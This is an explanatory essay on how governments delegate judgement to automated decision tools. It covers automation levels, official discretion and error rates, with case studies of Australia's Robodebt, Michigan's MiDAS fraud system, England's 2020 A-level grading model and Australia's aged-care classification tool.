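# Automated decision tools in governments and international organisations, and what their record shows about delegating judgement

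## What it means to delegate a judgement to a machine

Automated decision-making means using a computer system, rather than a human, to make all or part of a decision about a person or policy. Governments have done this since at least the 1960s. Tax offices, benefit agencies, courts and immigration services now use software to calculate entitlements, pick files for investigation or estimate how likely somebody is to reoffend. International organisations use it to choose which households receive aid and to warn of conflict. Much of this software is simple, such as fixed-rule systems, which apply rules that people wrote and learn nothing from data. Other tools produce a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person or case is to have a given outcome, usually based on past cases.

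An agency that uses either kind of tool delegates a decision, or one step of it, and remains answerable for the result. Officials have always delegated to one another. It is harder to say how much judgement the agency hands over with the step. Judgement here means weighing facts, values and circumstances that no rule settles in advance. Adding up three payslips takes no judgement, but deciding whether a claimant had a good enough reason for missing an appointment takes quite a lot.

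### The steps of a decision

In a hypothetical case, Marta cleans hotel rooms on irregular shifts, rents a flat with her son and applies for a rent allowance. The law gives 300 euros a month to tenants who earn less than 1,500, and it also lets the agency pay people who earn more if a refusal would cause "undue hardship".

The first step is to collect the facts, which a computer can do by retrieving Marta's wages from the tax office. One month is missing and has to be inferred. A program might use the average of the other months, which is harmless for a salaried clerk but risky for Marta, whose pay varies between 900 and 2,100. The next step is to predict whether her income will stay low and how likely the claim is to contain a false statement. A risk score expresses this kind of prediction as a number.

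Suppose Marta's income comes out at 1,560, which is 60 over the limit, but her son has asthma and the only cheaper flats nearby are damp. Somebody then has to weigh her circumstances against the limit. A programmer can automate this step, for instance by defining hardship as rent above 40 per cent of income, but the programmer's definition then replaces the open wording of the law. Next, somebody decides whether to grant or refuse, and how much to grant, and somebody acts on the decision by paying the money or sending the letter. If Marta objects, the decision is reviewed. A program can do that too, but if it reruns the same calculation on the same data, it will reach the same answer.

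A machine can take over any one of these steps while people keep the rest. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. A whole decision contains several such functions, so the question "did a computer decide this?" often has no yes-or-no answer, and people can exploit the vagueness. In an example from the philosopher James Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when it had only identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. People had decided to make the layoff, set its size and chosen seniority as the criterion.

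### Degrees of automation

The human role in a single step can be larger or smaller. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described this range with a ten-level scale that researchers still use.

| Level | What the computer does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
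| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among them and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or leaves it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time | Can veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it is programmed to | May never hear of it |
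| 10 | Decides and acts alone | None |

At level 4, Marta's caseworker sees a proposed refusal on the screen and can ignore it. At level 5, the refusal goes out only when the caseworker clicks to approve it. At level 6, it goes out on Friday unless the caseworker stops it. In an office with too many files, this means that at level 6 refusals go out even in cases nobody has opened, which would wait at level 5.

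Officials usually describe levels 5 and 6 as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the output or can change it before it takes effect. An override is a decision by that person to depart from the machine's recommendation. The scale records only what the person is allowed to do, which can differ from what they actually do because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias).

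Using one number for a whole system also hides differences between its stages. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In Marta's case, inference and prediction belong to the analysis stage, while weighing and deciding belong to selection. The model has no separate stage for review, which makes more sense for a cockpit than for a welfare office.

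The split matters because an agency can truthfully report that a human takes every final decision while the analysis runs at level 10. Marta's caseworker is then free to grant or refuse, but has to rely on an income figure that the caseworker cannot inspect. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A caseworker who receives a tidy file instead of gathering payslips loses the chance to notice an irregular wage that would have been obvious in them.

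### Discretion, and where computers moved it

Discretion is the freedom a rule leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes. The phrase "undue hardship" gives Marta's caseworker some discretion. Legislators leave it partly on purpose and partly because they cannot foresee every case. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that the welfare workers, police officers and teachers who deal with the public face to face make much of public policy through their use of discretion. Their routines and shortcuts add up to the policy that citizens experience, whatever the legislature intended. Lipsky also saw a contradiction built into the job, because the public expects these workers to respond to individuals while the caseload forces them to process people in bulk.

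*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who must give a scarce housing place to the most vulnerable household, but who can depart from that rule a limited number of times when another household would benefit more. The best strategy is to override the rule only if the gain today is at least the value of keeping the override for later. With two periods and a single override, that value is the average gain expected in the second period. If the default is right half the time, and an override in the other half gains 10 units of welfare on average, the expected gain is 5, so a caseworker who sees a gain of 4 today should save the override.

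So a sensible official will sometimes follow a rule that gets the case wrong, which makes a low override rate poor evidence that officials agree with a machine. Pokharel and colleagues found in records from homelessness services in St. Louis that caseworkers shifted their overrides towards whichever type of housing had had places open up recently, much as the model predicts. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The researchers had to reconstruct the default rule from the records, so some apparent overrides may be noise.

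Computers moved much of this freedom to the people who design the systems, according to *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), which traces the change in two Dutch agencies. Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of their students and set the amounts case by case. Mechanisation began in the mid-1960s with storage and printing. Each automated step required the step before it to be standardised, so forms and categories spread to earlier steps, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and after that a person looked at an application only if the student objected. The paper calls the phase of entering forms and pressing buttons a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that followed, nobody routinely handles individual cases, and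 the most important staff are those who design and link the systems.

Those designers exercise discretion of their own when they choose what a vague term means, which data count as income and which databases to connect. The Dutch designers had to turn the rules on student travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading. Because the misreading was in the program, it affected everyone the program handled, rather than one caseworker's caseload. Bovens and Zouridis thought that the designers' choices looked more like legislation than like the single decisions courts are used to reviewing. They wanted parliaments to review how law is translated into code and agencies to publish their decision trees.

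Some laws are easier to turn into code than others. A rule such as "if income is below 1,500, pay 300" can be coded almost as written, but somebody must first rewrite a law that lists interests for an official to balance. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and left open whether it would also apply to teaching, nursing or policing. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) extended the argument to agencies that use data science to decide where to put their resources and when to intervene. In these agencies, the designer may choose the data and the outcome from which a program derives the rule, rather than writing the rule directly.

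### Calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, thought that people should not hand over the weighing step, even to a machine that does it well. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which Berry (2023) discusses in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". Deciding, in his sense, is calculation, as in finding that 1,560 is more than 1,500 and so the claim fails. Choosing is judgement by someone who has values and lives among other people. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions, and might even get some of them right, but argued that they would do so on grounds that no human being should accept.

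Evidence of accuracy therefore cannot refute Weizenbaum, because he had already conceded accuracy. He also had a more practical worry, which Berry quotes from a 1972 article. He feared that if no human is responsible for a machine's output, the people it affects have no theory to dispute and no basis for a challenge.

Moor replied that Weizenbaum, in treating computers as outsiders to human affairs, had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A computer that never has a bacterial infection may still be good at choosing antibiotics. His example was MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that could explain its recommendations by citing its own rules. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its suggested therapies acceptable. Moor thought competence should be tested. Where standards are clear, as in betting on horses, the record of right and wrong answers is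 enough. Where they are fuzzy, as in grading essays or judging hardship, the tester also has to examine the reasons. He separated the ability to decide from the power to decide, which is a matter of authority. An agency can easily give a program that authority without having checked its ability.

Moor rejected the rule that humans must always be able to override a computer. If computers drove cars more safely than people, and accidents rose whenever people took back control, he saw a good moral case for not letting them do so. His one exception was that he would never delegate the choice of basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. In public administration, that exception covers a wide range of decisions. Defining hardship as rent above 40 per cent of income ranks Marta's rent above her son's lung health, in a line of code that looks like a technical setting. By Moor's test, a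 person should make that choice and answer for it. He also held that, because nobody can sue a computer, people remain responsible for what they delegate to it.

Another reply to Weizenbaum is that human judgement is often bad. Bovens and Zouridis report that officials in the old Dutch grant office gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and that a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education. Such an office suffers from both inconsistency, where the same facts lead to different results depending on who handles the file, and bias, where decisions consistently disadvantage some group. These anecdotes don't show how common either fault was. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems (programs that encode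 specialists' rules) fully supported them. But legal quality means conformity with the rules, so this finding does little to weaken Weizenbaum's objection.

A system with fixed rules is consistent, since the same inputs give the same output. But it keeps any bias in its rules and applies any mistake to everybody. *Robogovt* (Ng, 2025) recounts how the Australian scheme known as Robodebt inflated the debts of more than 600,000 people. Rigid rules can also be unfair. Under the automated Dutch system for speeding fines, drivers who could prove that the traffic sign had been missing no longer got a reduction, which a prosecutor could once have granted. *Digital discretion* (Busch and Henriksen), a review of 44 articles on computers and official discretion, found that the technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public service while weakening professional and relational ones.

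### Counting the errors

Testing competence requires measures, and three of them are easy to confuse. Suppose a benefit agency runs 10,000 claims through a program that flags suspected fraud, and someone later establishes which claims were fraudulent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

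The base rate is the share of all cases that have the property the agency is looking for (200 out of 10,000, or 2 per cent). The false positive rate is the share of blameless cases that the program flags (490 out of 9,800, or 5 per cent). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that are blameless (490 out of 650, or about 75 per cent).

A minister can correctly say that the program wrongly flags only one honest claimant in twenty, and a lawyer can correctly say that three in four of the people it flags are innocent. The figures differ so much because the base rate of fraud is low. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a small percentage of them is more people than all the frauds. If 20 per cent of the claims had been fraudulent, the same program, still catching 80 per cent of frauds and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest claims, would have flagged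 1,600 frauds and 400 honest people, a false discovery rate of 20 per cent. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because the program in the table is right about 94.7 per cent of claims, while a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 98 per cent.

With a risk score, the agency also has to choose the score above which it flags a case. A lower cut-off catches some of the 40 missed frauds but also flags more honest people. The agency can calculate how many honest claimants are flagged for each fraud caught, which is about three in the table, but whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A request for a payslip does much less harm than a frozen payment.

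Real agencies seldom have the full table. An agency that investigates only the flagged claims can calculate the program's false discovery rate, provided the investigations are sound, but it learns nothing about the other 9,350 claims. To estimate the base rate or the false positive rate, the agency would also have to check a random sample of the claims that were not flagged.

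## Automatic debt and fraud findings in Australia and Michigan

Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the payments office Centrelink, and Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency each used a program that compared two sets of records. Both agencies treated a mismatch as proof against the person concerned, rather than a reason to investigate, unless that person could disprove it. The Australian scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and became known as Robodebt, produced debts. The Michigan system, MiDAS, issued findings of fraud from 2013 to 2015. Both systems used fixed rules and arithmetic that a clerk could do on paper, and much of the damage came from taking an average.

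### From a year's wages to a debt

People on income support in Australia report their earnings to Centrelink every two weeks, and it pays them less for fortnights in which they earn more. The tax office's records are less detailed, showing what each employer paid a person over a financial year or part of one.

According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the program divided the tax office's figure evenly among the fortnights of the period under review and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the averaged figure indicated an overpayment, the program generated a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income by a deadline. If they sent nothing, or too little to explain the gap, the program treated them as having earned the averaged amount in every fortnight, recalculated their benefit and issued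 a debt. The agency could then recover the money from tax refunds or bank accounts.

Suppose Jo earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight from July to December, then has no work and claims unemployment benefit from January to June. The Australian financial year starts in July, so the tax office holds a single figure of 26,000 dollars for the year, which averages 1,000 dollars a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
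|---|---|---|
| What Jo earned | 2,000 | 0 |
| What Jo reported to Centrelink | Not claiming | 0 |
| Averaged income | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Income Jo appears to have hidden | Not claiming | 1,000 |

Jo told the truth every time but still appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars in income. The size of the debt depends on the income test. Under a simplified, invented test, the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. An income of 1,000 dollars a fortnight cuts the benefit by 450 dollars. Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment is 5,850 dollars, or 90 per cent of what Jo received.

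The averaged figure adds up to the right total for the year but is wrong in all 26 fortnights. The errors do not cancel out for Jo, because averaging understates Jo's income before January, when Jo was not claiming.

More exact employment dates would have helped Jo. The program often spread earnings over the period of employment the employer had declared, and if Jo's employer had declared July to December, none of the money would have been counted in the months of the claim. But employers did not have to give dates more exact than the financial year, according to the *Report* (2023) of the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, republished by Tasmanian Times. Exact dates would not have helped someone like Marta, whose pay changes from month to month.

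Jo's situation was common. Deanna Amato, who brought a test case against the government, had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student payment for the second half. Averaging is accurate for people on a steady wage, but the scheme applied it to people who rarely had one. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed departmental data for the royal commission, wrote in The Conversation in 2023 that among recipients with earnings, under 3 per cent of those on youth payments and around 5 per cent of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over a whole year. Among those whose income varied, more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed from their average by more than 200 dollars a fortnight.

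### The checks that Robodebt replaced

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. According to the royal commission, a mismatch in those years only opened an inquiry. Staff picked the 20,000 or so files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation, and if there wasn't, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers sometimes averaged income, but in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their actual earnings.

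Under Robodebt, the tax figure became sufficient evidence of a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. The job of finding payslips passed from officers with legal powers to recipients, who had none. The review period also grew to about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

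The old reviews had started with the cases most likely to involve overpayment. The new scheme covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and the royal commission thought the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money overpaid in those years. The base rate of overpayment among the remaining files was therefore probably lower, so an equally accurate test would have produced a larger share of false findings. At the same time, the department replaced the test with a weaker one. Once the online system was fully running, in September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files staff had once reviewed in a year.

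When people did not reply, the program averaged their income by default. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Many of the rest had moved house, no longer checked an online account they had once used for benefits, or did not understand the request. People who did reply could also have their income averaged. Those who logged on were asked to confirm an annual total, and many did because it was correct, but nobody warned them that this would allow the program to spread it across the year. By 27 January 2017, the department's figures showed that 99,404 people had debts based on averaged income, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

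### Scale and harm

The Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at 1.763 billion Australian dollars or more. The government claimed them from about 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of those people paid back some 751 million dollars in total. Ng's count of more than 600,000 people, quoted in the previous section, is close to the size of the class in the lawsuit, which was about 648,000. That class included some 202,000 people whose debts rested largely on payslips and bank statements, and the court thought their case against the government was weak.

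The averaged debts were invalid because averaging alone could not prove them, as the government conceded in 2019. This does not mean that all 433,000 people owed nothing, and the government argued that some had been overpaid. Robodebt has no error rate to compare with Michigan's, because calculating one would have required checking payslips, and the government then cancelled or refunded the averaged debts instead.

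People who objected to the settlement told the court about financial hardship, anxiety and shame at being treated as welfare cheats. Several described thoughts of suicide, and one mother said that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money and that he had not owed it. A court approving a settlement does not test each such account, but the royal commission reached a similar view of the scheme's effects after 303 hours of hearings. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Others paid money they did not owe because they could not face contesting the debt.

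The scheme also failed financially. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, most of it from Robodebt. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023) puts the eventual net cost at about 3 billion dollars. Part of the cost came from hiring large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries because the online system worked so badly.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

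Michigan's unemployment insurance agency had reasons to look for overpayments. Carr notes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) that the agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession, and that the state's auditor thought it might have missed millions in overpayments. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013.

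The program flagged a claim when an employer's records differed from what the claimant had reported, as a federal court explained in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, published by vLex. Employers reported wages by the quarter and claimants reported them by the week, so the agency spread the quarterly figure evenly across its weeks. Somebody who earned 6,500 dollars in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, and claimed benefits for the other eight, would appear to have earned 500 dollars in every week of the claim.

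In Australia such a mismatch led to a debt, while in Michigan it could lead to a finding of fraud, which requires intent as well as an overpayment. To assess intent, MiDAS sent flagged claimants multiple-choice questions, including whether they had intentionally provided false information, and gave them ten days to answer. It then ran the answers through logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules. Certain answers produced a fraud finding, and so did failing to return the form, according to a later ruling in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023), available on FindLaw.

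A missing reply is very weak evidence of intent, particularly when the person may never have received the question. The program searched claims going back six years. In an early summary of the case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described claimants' allegations that questionnaires went to dormant online accounts or were never sent. The allegations fit the account in *Automated Stategraft* (2024) by Rachael Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused. Kohl writes that the agency also posted its findings to old addresses, and that a finding became final after 30 days whether or not the person had received it.

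Claimants then had to repay the benefits and a penalty of four times that amount, plus interest. A claimant who had received 10,000 dollars in benefits owed 50,000 dollars before interest. The agency could collect the debt by taking tax refunds and garnishing wages.

The appeals court described the procedure more favourably in its 2023 ruling. For the four claimants still in that case, the agency had sent questionnaires and notices, offered several levels of appeal, and taken no money until months or years after the finding. The judges granted two managers immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, and they left open whether it was unconstitutional. The ruling offers little information about people who never saw a notice and so could not use a right of appeal that expired after 30 days.

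### What Michigan's own reviews found

Michigan, unlike Australia, went back over its findings. In an early review in 2015, the agency withdrew about 8,500 cases from a backlog of appeals for its own staff to check. FOX 17 (2015), a local television station, reported that staff had upheld only 582 of the first 7,328 as fraud, about 8 per cent.

A larger review in 2016 covered 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). By May 2017 the agency had also reviewed 14,454 cases that the computer had flagged but in which staff had played some part, and had reversed 47.5 per cent of them, it reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency published its final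 figures that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). MIRS News Service reported the total number of reversals in *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

| Findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, 2016 review | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, to May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
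| Computer alone, final | 40,195 | About 34,200 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |
| All, final | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

The 93 per cent figure became famous, and people have often applied it too broadly. Kohl, for instance, applies it to all of the more than 60,000 findings, but the final figure for those was 70 per cent. It is too high even for the cases that the computer decided alone. If the 22,427 cases in the first review all belong to the final group of 40,195, the agency reversed only about 74 per cent of the rest. All these shares are false discovery rates, so they don't measure what proportion of honest claimants MiDAS accused, or how much fraud it missed.

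A person cleared of fraud could still have been overpaid. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency maintained in August 2017 that this was true of most of the people it had cleared, and that they had not intended fraud. If so, the program had often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly treated it as fraud. The agency was judging its own work, so it had some interest in this conclusion. The distinction mattered a great deal to the people concerned, because an honest mistake did not carry the fourfold penalty.

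In the cases that involved staff, the reasons for reversal are more direct evidence that the arithmetic was at fault. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72 per cent of the reversals reported in May to averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Reviewers reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers were often slow to help. Some of these claimants may therefore have worked in the disputed weeks, but the agency had no evidence that they did. In another 15 per cent of reversals, staff reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 5 per cent there had been no overpayment.

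In the final figures, the error rate was 85 per cent for cases the program decided alone and 44 per cent for those the agency described as having staff involvement and contact with the claimant. The difference does not measure the effect of adding a person, because nobody assigned the cases at random and the groups probably differed before anyone opened a file. Claimants who replied, and whose replies needed reading, may have left more evidence on file, for or against them, than those the program found guilty because they did not reply. The boundary between the groups also seems to have changed. In May the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement, and in August it counted 22,589, although the total under review had grown. Both groups leave out the 4,955 cases that appeals had already settled.

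Investigators were a poor safeguard here. Staff had been involved in the 22,589 findings in the second group, and the agency later abandoned nearly half of them. An investigator who accepts an averaged wage as evidence of work in a particular week will repeat the program's mistake.

### Faults in the programs and choices by people

Both systems did things their designers did not intend. Robodebt sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same wages twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms. Government Technology reported that appeal judges in Michigan saw signs that the agency had lost or corrupted claimants' records when it moved them from a 30-year-old mainframe, though officials would neither confirm nor deny it.

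Engineers can repair faults of that kind, but averaging was part of the Australian scheme's design. The department paused its online system in January 2017 to make improvements, then resumed it and continued averaging. The practice did not depend on the software. In a manual version of the scheme in 2015, staff handled the cases and still relied on the tax figure to raise a debt when nobody replied. Automation made it practical to repeat the error hundreds of thousands of times. Centrelink made a related error in a separate practice called income apportionment. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) explains that when a payslip did not line up with the reporting fortnight, Centrelink spread the pay over days and fortnights the person had not worked.

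Officials in Canberra knew about the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, was briefed that legislation would be needed, and agreed that the two departments should work on it. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required. The royal commission found it not credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan had changed in the meantime.

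The evidence on how much of this was deliberate has grown. In 2021 the judge in the class action saw little to show that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to call it a "stuff-up". The royal commission, with far more documents, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the royal commission. It found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, had misled the ombudsman in 2017. It judged both acts to be serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct as the law defines it.

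Some of the most harmful choices were smaller and involved no deceit. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website, because the projected savings depended on keeping human contact low. They consulted no welfare organisations and launched the online system without testing its screens on users. No one worked out the legal grounds for adding a 10 per cent penalty to the debts, a penalty that assumed the person had broken a duty to report income.

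Michigan's managers were also warned. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against using logic trees to find fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021). The court could not tell from the record which director had received the advice. Geskey had not reviewed whether spreading quarterly wages was legal. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director from April 2014, switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a federal official wrote that fraud findings needed a full investigation and could not be left to an automated system. Moffett-Massey replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. She testified that, apart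 from occasional minor problems, MiDAS had done what the agency expected.

State law set the fourfold penalty, which legislators later cut to 100 per cent of the benefits. Penalties and interest went into a state fund, and according to Michigan Public's *State review*, that money grew from a little over 3 million dollars in 2011 to about 155 million in 2016, when the legislature took 10 million from the fund to help balance the budget. The state made money from wrong findings that nobody contested, including those against people who had never opened the letter, though the growth does not prove that anybody set out to accuse innocent people.

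## Formulas that replaced an assessor's judgement: exam grades and care needs

Robodebt and MiDAS relied on records alone. In England's 2020 exam grading and the home-care systems of Australia and Arkansas, a professional who had taught or met each person still assessed them. A formula then turned that assessment into a grade, a budget or a number of hours, and the professional had little or no power to change the result.

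### How England graded pupils without exams

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. According to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, pupils would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. The stakes were highest for A levels, which pupils take at about 18 and universities use to decide whom to admit.

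Schools sent the exam boards a grade for every pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils within each grade. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) describes the grade as the school's best judgement of how the pupil would have done. Ofqual, the regulator, argued in *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020) that grades and rankings together would "enable exam boards to issue the fairest possible results".

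In most A-level classes, however, only the ranking went into the calculation. Ofqual started from the share of the school's pupils who had got each grade in that subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted those shares for prior attainment, meaning how well pupils had done in earlier exams, mostly the GCSEs they take at 16. National data showed which A-level grades usually followed from which GCSE results, so the model could predict a spread of grades both for this year's class and for the school's past classes. For each grade, the calculation was:

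new share = past share + *r* × (predicted share for this year's class − predicted share for past classes)

Here *r* is the proportion of this year's class whose earlier results were available. The exam boards went down the teachers' ranking and gave out grades according to the new shares. A final step shifted the grade boundaries to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

Past results are a poor guide when a class has few pupils. The formula therefore left teachers' grades unchanged in classes of up to about five, and gave them some weight in classes of up to about fifteen.

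### A strong pupil in a school with no top grades

Suppose Leila is top of a chemistry class of 20, in a school where nobody has got an A* (the highest grade) in three years. Her teachers recommend her for one. Nationally, 40 per cent of pupils with GCSE results like hers get an A*. Because she is one pupil in 20, this adds 2 percentage points to her class's predicted share of A*s. The rest of the class resembles earlier classes, whose predicted share was 1 per cent, so this year's predicted share is 3 per cent.

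The school's past share of A* grades is zero. If every pupil's GCSE results are available, the model adds the difference of 2 points, which for 20 pupils gives 0.4 of an A*. Leaving aside the final national adjustment, that rounds to none, so Leila gets an A at best. In a school across town where 20 per cent of pupils usually get an A*, a similar class receives four A*s, and a pupil with Leila's GCSE results who ranks third gets one. If Leila's class had only four pupils, she would have received the A* her teachers gave her.

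An A might be a fair guess from her GCSE results alone. But her teachers had also seen her work in the two years since. In the model, what they knew could raise her rank in the class but could not increase the number of A*s available to it.

### Who lost, who gained and what replaced the model

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August 2020. The model had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2 per cent. Ofqual did not accept the teachers' grades as they stood because those grades would have given an A or A* to about 38 per cent of entries, up from about 25 per cent in 2019.

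Even with the model, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points in fee-paying schools and by 2.0 points in comprehensives, the state schools that take pupils of all abilities. The exemption for small classes probably explains part of the gap. Fee-paying schools have more small classes, and pupils in those classes kept their teachers' more generous grades.

Ofqual had tested the model on the 2019 exams. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for that year, so it ranked pupils by the marks they got, which made the test easier than the real task. Even so, in many subjects the model got a third or more of individual grades wrong, usually by one grade. It was much better at reproducing the national pattern of results, which was one of the things Ofqual designed it to do.

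The government gave up the model on 17 August, when the decision was made to award the schools' own grades (Ofqual, *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020). Pupils kept the calculated grade where it was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Leila would have got her A* back. A pupil with a strict teacher would have gained less from the change than an equally good pupil with a lenient one, and the final results contained all the inflation the model was meant to prevent.

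### What Australia's assessors enter and what they can change

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for services such as cleaning, personal care and nursing so that older people can stay in their homes. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight classifications for ongoing care, each with a quarterly budget. When the programme began in November 2025, the yearly amounts ran from 10,731 Australian dollars at level 1 to 78,106 at level 8, according to *Support at Home classifications 1–8*, a guide by the care provider Trilogy Care. A person at level 4 got about 10,000 dollars a year less than a person at level 5.

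An assessor visits or phones the person and fills in a questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool, on matters such as health, mobility, memory and social contact. Some answers lead to further tests. For example, if the person reports incontinence and agrees to more questions, the assessor can complete a standard scale, and the software adds up the score. Once the assessor finalises the form, an algorithm assigns the classification, and a separate one sets the person's priority for receiving a place. According to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, the department says the classification algorithm is a set of rules written into the Aged Care Rules 2025, not artificial intelligence.

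Assessors can click to accept or override the result. However, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care* (2026), a guide for assessors, forbids them from using the override to move anyone to a different ongoing level. It also forbids delegates, the officials who approve assessments, from approving such a change. An assessor may send someone to short-term restorative care or recommend residential care, but may not give ongoing support to a person the tool has found ineligible. If a reassessment produces a lower level than the person already has, the assessor must recommend the existing level. This protects current clients from a cut but does not help new clients whom the tool has placed too low.

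Assessors had expected to be able to adjust the tool's results, and HelloCare noted that the department's guidance of May 2025 allowed this. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing was told the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If both dates are right, the department was still telling assessors they could adjust results about a year after the government had decided to end that power.

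### Complaints, reviews and promised changes

In his *Senate Speech* of March 2026, Senator Paul Scarr described a person with motor neurone disease who had asked for more support, and objected that assessors could not override the tool's result. By June, people had made 989 requests for review, according to HelloCare (2026). Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reported that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes.

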